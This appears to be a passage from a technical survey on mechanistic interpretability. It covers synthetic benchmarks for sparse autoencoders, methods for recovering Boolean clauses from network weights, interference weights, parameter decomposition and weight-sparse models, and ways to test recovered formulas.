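Artificial data lets researchers compare a dictionary with the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates data from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is first set to on or off, then given a strength if it is on. Some features are correlated, and some form hierarchies in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be on only if "dog" is. On average, 34 features are on in each input.

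They trained several types of autoencoder with 4,096 features each, allowing between 15 and 45 to be active at a time. They tested how well each dictionary feature detected the closest planted feature, using the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. Matryoshka autoencoders scored highest, at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels scored 0.974, so most of the information the autoencoders missed was present in the activations. Matching Pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly.

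Allowing more features to be active made the dictionary detect more of the true cases but also produced more false alarms. Allowing too few can change the features themselves. Suppose A and B have directions at right angles, both are on at strength 1, and the autoencoder is allowed only one direction. Choosing A's direction leaves a squared error of 1, while a direction halfway between A and B leaves none. When only A is on, the halfway direction leaves an error of 0.5, so it gives a lower average error than A's direction if A and B occur together often enough. The dictionary then has a single feature with strengths of 0, 0.71 and 1.41 in place of two Boolean ones, and A AND B looks like a threshold on a graded quantity.

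Nobody knows the right number of active features in a language model, and reconstruction is a poor guide to it. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 80 in GPT-2, explained variance rose from 86.2 to 90.2 percent. But the share of stable features fell from 61.9 to 49.9 percent, and the share of unstable ones rose from 5.3 to 11.8 percent.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an autoencoder that fails on their benchmark is unlikely to work on a real model, because the benchmark guarantees that every feature is a direction. This argument depends on the benchmark's other settings being realistic. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how much those features overlap, and a model with less overlap than the benchmark could be easier. An autoencoder that succeeds on the benchmark could still fail on a language model, because language models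 also represent some quantities on circles and other curves.

The planted features are only partly Boolean, because their strengths vary and a specific feature's strength depends on its parent's. The dictionaries are also a quarter of the size of the planted set, so a high F1 score shows that the dictionary's features are accurate, not that the dictionary is complete. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same planted features to check scores that researchers apply to language models, but only three of those scores can be checked this way. The benchmark also has no layer that reads the planted features. Testing the proposal of Adler and colleagues would require adding a layer that computes known formulas from the planted features, then checking whether WD* reveals those formulas.

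## Recovering Boolean functions from the weights of a large network

Knowing the correct direction for every feature that a layer reads would give researchers a reliable table, WD*, with one row per neuron and one column per feature. They would still have to find the clauses in this table, which would have thousands of columns, and then work out which features the next layer receives.

### Decoding one layer after another

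Adler and colleagues propose a way to do this, which they call cascading feature disentanglement. It starts from their factorisation of each weight matrix as W = CD, with the codes in C, and runs as follows:

1. Multiply W₁ by the known embedding C₀ to estimate C₁.
2. Use the codes in C₁ to work out which new features the first layer computes, and what pattern of neuron activations each one produces.
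3. Collect those patterns as the columns of a matrix, D₂*.
4. Multiply W₂ by D₂* to estimate C₂, and repeat for the next layer.

Adler and colleagues have carried out only step 1, on networks with one hidden layer. They have no general method for step 2. They compare their proposal to Diffie and Hellman's idea of public-key cryptography, which came before the RSA algorithm that implemented it.

The bias and the ReLU make step 2 difficult. In the five-neuron network for (A AND B) OR (C AND D), one neuron computes ReLU(A + B + C + D − 1). It outputs 1 when only A and B are on and 1 when only C and D are on, but 3 when all four are on, because the bias is subtracted only once. A matrix with one column per clause would predict 2. The neuron also outputs 1 when only A and D are on, although neither clause is true, so D₂* would need further columns for activity that represents no clause.

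Step 2 also depends on weights that the procedure has not yet decoded. The neuron ReLU(A − B) can be part of the code for A AND B or half of an XOR, depending on its output weights. In a deeper network, those output weights are in W₂, which step 4 is supposed to decode using the results of step 2.

Mistakes in identifying features would also accumulate from layer to layer. If each feature combines two features from the layer below, identifying a feature in the fifth layer depends on 31 identifications, including its own. If each has an independent 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all 31 are correct is about 20 percent. Training a sparse autoencoder at every layer would avoid this accumulation, but each autoencoder would still miss some features and divide others wrongly.

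### What a transformer adds

In the networks Adler and colleagues describe, each layer reads only the layer before it. A transformer layer reads the residual stream, so layer 20 can combine a feature from layer 3 with one from layer 19. D* therefore needs a column for every feature that an earlier layer wrote and no layer since has removed.

Normalisation makes the threshold needed to detect a given number of true variables depend on how many features are active. If k features are on, all at strength 1 and at right angles, the vector has length √k, so rescaling it to a fixed length gives each feature a strength proportional to 1/√k. At length 1, that strength is 0.5 with four features on and 0.25 with sixteen. One true variable of a clause in the first case then gives the same total as two in the second, so no fixed threshold can be used to distinguish one from two in both cases. The problem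 is smaller if the number of active features stays roughly constant.

Many recent models, including the Llama family, use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron computes two values from its input and multiplies them. If one value detects A and the other detects B, their product computes A AND B without a negative bias. Each feature also has two weights on every neuron instead of one, so a pair of features has 16 sign patterns instead of four. Nobody has worked out which of these patterns would serve as codes.

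Attention adds clauses whose variables sit at different positions in the text, such as "this word is a name and that earlier word is the same name". An attention head scores each pair of positions by multiplying a query from one by a key from the other, so its table has an entry for every pair of features. With 16,384 features, each head's table has 268 million entries. Even a complete table for one head may show only part of a computation, because the computation can be spread across heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the attention weights of a small model into simple parts and found that most of the query and key parts had weight in every head.

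### Matches that arise by chance

A wide table contains a huge number of possible clauses. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, and Gerasimov and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 features for that model. There are about 3.0 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose four of these features.

If each weight in the table is positive with probability one half, independently of the others, then four given columns are all positive in an average of one row out of 16, or 192 of the 3,072 rows. The number of such rows follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of 13.4. The expected number of sets of four columns that reach some higher count is the number of sets multiplied by the probability that one set reaches it, even though the sets overlap.

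The probability that a random set reaches 310 rows is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the expected number of sets that do so by chance is 0.84. This is the lowest count for which the expected number is below one, and at 316 it falls to 0.03. A normal curve would set the threshold too low, at 301, because the binomial distribution has a longer upper tail. About 84 random sets would reach 301.

A real code also gets some chance matches on the neurons outside it. To reach 310 on average, it would need all-positive weights on about 126 neurons of its own, or 4 percent of the layer. Other searches change the requirement as follows:

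| Search | Possible sets | Average rows by chance | Rows needed to stand out | Neurons in the real code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 16,384 features | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 192 | 310 | 126 |
| Four that occur together somewhere in a billion tokens | at most 3.6 × 10¹³ | 192 | 302 | 117 |
| Four of 100 preselected features | 3.9 million | 192 | 264 | 77 |
| Three of 16,384 | 7.3 × 10¹¹ | 384 | 519 | 154 |
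| Two of 16,384 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 768 | 907 | 185 |
| Four of 16,384, counting only weights in the largest third | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 | 24 | 22 |

The second row assumes that 32 features are active on each token, which gives 35,960 sets of four per token. Ruling out sets whose features never occur together barely lowers the bar, because the bar depends only weakly on the number of sets. For the same reason, allowing negated variables, which gives 16 sign patterns to search for, raises the bar only from 310 to 315. Smaller clauses are easier to search for but harder to detect from signs alone, because two columns often agree by chance.

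Weight size makes by far the largest difference. The last row assumes that all the weights in a real code are among the largest third, while in a random table a weight's size is independent of its sign and of the other weights.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation, because dictionary features often have similar directions. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.7, a neuron with random weights has positive weights from both 37 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. A set of four that contains one such pair would be all-positive in about 287 rows, and a set with two such pairs in about 428, which is well over the threshold even if the neurons compute no clause. A search would therefore need to compare each set's count with the count expected from the directions of its features.

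### Connections that nobody needs

Overlap between feature directions, like random signs, can produce false clauses. Each neuron in GPT-2 Small has 768 incoming weights, but its row in the table has 16,384 entries. Training can set at most 768 of those entries independently, and the overlaps between feature directions determine the other 95 percent. If a neuron reads only feature A, a feature B whose direction overlaps with A's by 0.1 gets a weight of 0.1 on that neuron. A method that uses only signs would treat that weight the same as A's weight of 1.

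Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They offer two main definitions. The first defines interference as the difference between the observed weights and the weights the network would have if its features did not have to share dimensions. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it does not make the network's predictions worse. Interference weights do affect the output, so a formula that leaves them out only approximates the network.

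Olah and colleagues twice trained a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each time from a different random start. The real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy model, real and interference weights had similar sizes, so discarding small weights could not separate them.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then calculated the total connection between every pair of tokens, positions, features and output words along each path. This turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections.

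For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The model still predicts "E" because other paths outweigh this connection.

Turner and colleagues measured how much each connection affects the output and whether it improves the predictions. They found helpful and harmful connections at every weight size, which undermines a search that relies on large weights. Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01. But about 48 percent of a random sample of connections were helpful on average, so removing interference would still leave tens of millions of connections to explain in a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would make the remaining connections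 sparser.

Their analysis also includes something close to a logical rule. One feature is active on line breaks inside repeated blocks of program declarations. Attention supplies a graded signal for this kind of code, while strong negative connections from other whitespace characters keep the feature off. The rule is roughly "in this kind of code AND NOT other whitespace". Reading the largest weights would have given a completely different rule, because the largest positive connections come from the position in the text and a second path, through attention, almost exactly cancels them.

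The computation needed to measure the effect of every connection grows quickly with the number of features. Olah and colleagues mention dictionaries with tens of millions of features, which have at least 10¹⁴ possible pairs. They instead suggest estimates that take less computation, such as the average effect of a connection on real text.

### Why no general search can be fast

Even a perfect table would not make it easy to find the shortest correct description of a network, as the following construction shows. A ReLU network can compute any logical formula that is an AND of clauses such as (x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃). Each clause has a neuron that outputs 1 when the clause is false, which for this example is ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). The network's output is ReLU(1 − the sum of those neurons), which is 1 when every clause is true and 0 otherwise.

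Suppose a network computes a Boolean formula. If no setting of the variables makes the formula true, the network always outputs 0, and the smallest circuit that matches it on every input is an empty one. A program that always found the smallest circuit could therefore decide whether any such formula can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. The argument concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. It also requires a match on every input, whereas most researchers only check a sample.

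Finding a minimal circuit takes fewer checks under a weaker definition of "minimal". *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares several definitions. For a network with 10,000 components, finding a circuit with at least one essential part takes about 14 checks, while finding one in which every part is essential can take up to about 100 million.

A circuit can meet even the stricter of these two guarantees without being the only explanation of what the network computes. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network of six components whose outputs are combined by XOR. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0, so the whole network computes x₂. The first three components together also compute x₂, and removing any one of them breaks this. Yet the first component computes x₂ by itself, and so do the second and fourth together, though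 neither of those two does so alone.

Hadad and colleagues used verification software to guarantee that circuits in vision models match the full model over a whole range of inputs. In language models, researchers usually define a behaviour with a set of prompts, and the circuit they find depends on which prompts they choose. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can change the circuit substantially.

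### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition needs no separate dictionary because it splits the weight matrices themselves. It expresses a matrix W as a sum of parts uvᵀ, each of which reads the activation along the direction v and writes its result along the direction u. In the first matrix of an MLP layer, v is a direction in the residual stream and u lists that direction's weights on the neurons. The vectors v therefore play the role of D and the vectors u the role of C, so one could in principle look for codes by matching the u vectors.

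A matrix can be split in many ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Braun and colleagues train a second network to predict how important each part is for each token. Weakening any combination of parts with an importance of 0, by any amount, should not change the model's output. During training, an optimiser searches for the combinations that change the output most.

This requirement discourages the splitting that is a problem in sparse autoencoders. If the method replaced one real part with many specialised copies, the copies it marked as unnecessary could still be left on, and their combined output would be too large. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the number in their main run, the number in use stayed about the same.

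Braun and colleagues applied the method to all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used 9,972 parts in total and an average of 205 per token. Weakening the unneeded parts at random raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27 percent of its training. Removing them entirely raised the loss to 2.94, which the original had reached after 12 percent. When an optimiser had 20 steps to find a damaging combination of parts to weaken, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, but with 160 steps it was 25. The parts therefore don't fully meet the requirement that defines them, though Braun and colleagues say that complete resistance to such a search might not be desirable.

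*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extended parameter decomposition to larger models by training the parts together with a sparse dictionary of activation features. Each part has a gate that is either on or off for a given token, but the part's contribution still grows with the activation it reads. The paper decomposed one matrix from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, using two billion tokens of text per matrix.

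To test whether the parts were interpretable, the researchers showed a language model four examples that activated a part and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. For parts of the Qwen matrix, it succeeded 57 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for parts found by Braun and colleagues' method and 20 percent for guessing. The comparison may disadvantage the older method, which Braun and colleagues designed to decompose a whole model at once. Removing parts chosen to change one feature was 6.7 times as specific to that feature as removing the same number of random parts.

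Only the GPT-2 matrix was the first matrix of an MLP layer, the kind whose columns would show codes. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 parts. They traced a circuit that identifies the right name in a sentence, but some of its parts are only partly understood, and they did not try to write the circuit as a formula.

### Training networks with few connections

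Researchers can also train a network so that its weights are easier to read. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. When sparse and ordinary models performed equally well on a set of simple Python tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Interpreting each circuit by hand took the researchers about a day of work.

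*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes a broader test, in which a language model wrote an explanation of when a single weight matters and then checked it on new data. According to the paper, 17 to 35 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed, compared with 5 to 9 percent in two ordinary models.

Sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect to train frontier models this way. They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, using small trained maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" value and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output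 the other mark. A second, similar experiment had a weaker effect.

A readable circuit can still be wrong about how the full model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiments with some changes and extracted a circuit for a nonsense task, writing "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for a real pronoun task, and was over 95 percent accurate. The method deletes nodes until a small set gives the right answers, so it can produce a circuit that the full model never uses.

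The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Largest network | Match with the network | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | 67 million parameters, whole model except embeddings | Loss of 2.84 to 3.02, compared with 2.71 | Training 38,912 candidate parts and a network that predicts their importance |
| Cao and colleagues | One matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model; all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small | Edits 2.7 to 6.7 times as specific as random ones | Two billion tokens for each of the single matrices |
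| Gao and colleagues | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Small circuits reach a set accuracy on each task, but may differ from what the model does | 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation |

None of them yet produces Boolean formulas. They produce smaller pieces among which one could look for formulas, and the pieces can be graded.

### How to check a recovered formula

A method should first recover planted formulas, for example from a layer added to the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, without inventing others.

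The comparison has to use truth tables, because a network may compute the planted function by a different formula. Adler and colleagues trained a network on an AND of clauses such as (x₃ OR x₁₁). The network learned codes for clauses such as (NOT x₃ AND NOT x₁₁), combined them with OR, and negated the result. The formulas are logically equivalent, but a clause-by-clause comparison would count every clause as wrong.

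The method should then find almost nothing in a layer with random weights. The best control is to shuffle the weights in W and multiply the shuffled matrix by the same D*. The table then keeps the correlations between similar features, so the test would reveal false matches that push unrelated sets above 310 rows. A nonsense task like Drori's is a similar control for methods that extract circuits.

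A formula that passes these checks should predict the network's behavior on inputs not used to find it. In Adler and colleagues' vision task, detecting four 1s in a row, the codes identified the exact set of matching positions for 83 percent of new inputs, even though the network had learned only to report whether there was a match. This decoding ignored the negative witnesses, which may explain some of its errors.

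The most informative inputs are those on which rival formulas disagree. Drori extracted circuits using sentences about one man and one woman, where "refer to the first person" and "avoid the second person's gender" give the same pronoun. When both people had the same gender, many of the circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer, while the full model gave it 81 percent on average. Gao and colleagues had more success with their circuit for closing lists. They used it to predict correctly that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would cause the model to make a mistake. They also used it to predict the model's failure on long lists, which affected ordinary models of similar ability too.

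For a clause of four variables, the hardest cases have exactly three variables on. If each variable is independently on for 0.2 percent of tokens, any particular three occur together only about eight times in a billion tokens. Researchers would therefore have to set the features directly by changing the activations, and try all sixteen combinations.

The strongest test of a recovered clause is to edit it. Suppose the clause is A AND B AND C AND D, and its neurons compute ReLU(A + B + C + D − 3). Replacing D's weights on those neurons with weights for another feature, E, should turn the clause into A AND B AND C AND E. The result should change for only two of the 32 combinations of the five features: A, B, C and D on with E off, and A, B, C and E on with D off. The edit does not change the biases, which matters because other clauses share them.

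Because feature directions overlap, the edit will also disturb other features a little. Researchers should compare it with random edits of the same size, as Cao and colleagues did, and check that unrelated behaviour stays the same. Braun and colleagues made such an edit on a small scale when they rewrote how their model predicts emoticons. Researchers who edit a clause should also test intermediate feature strengths to confirm that the clause is Boolean and not a product of four graded features.
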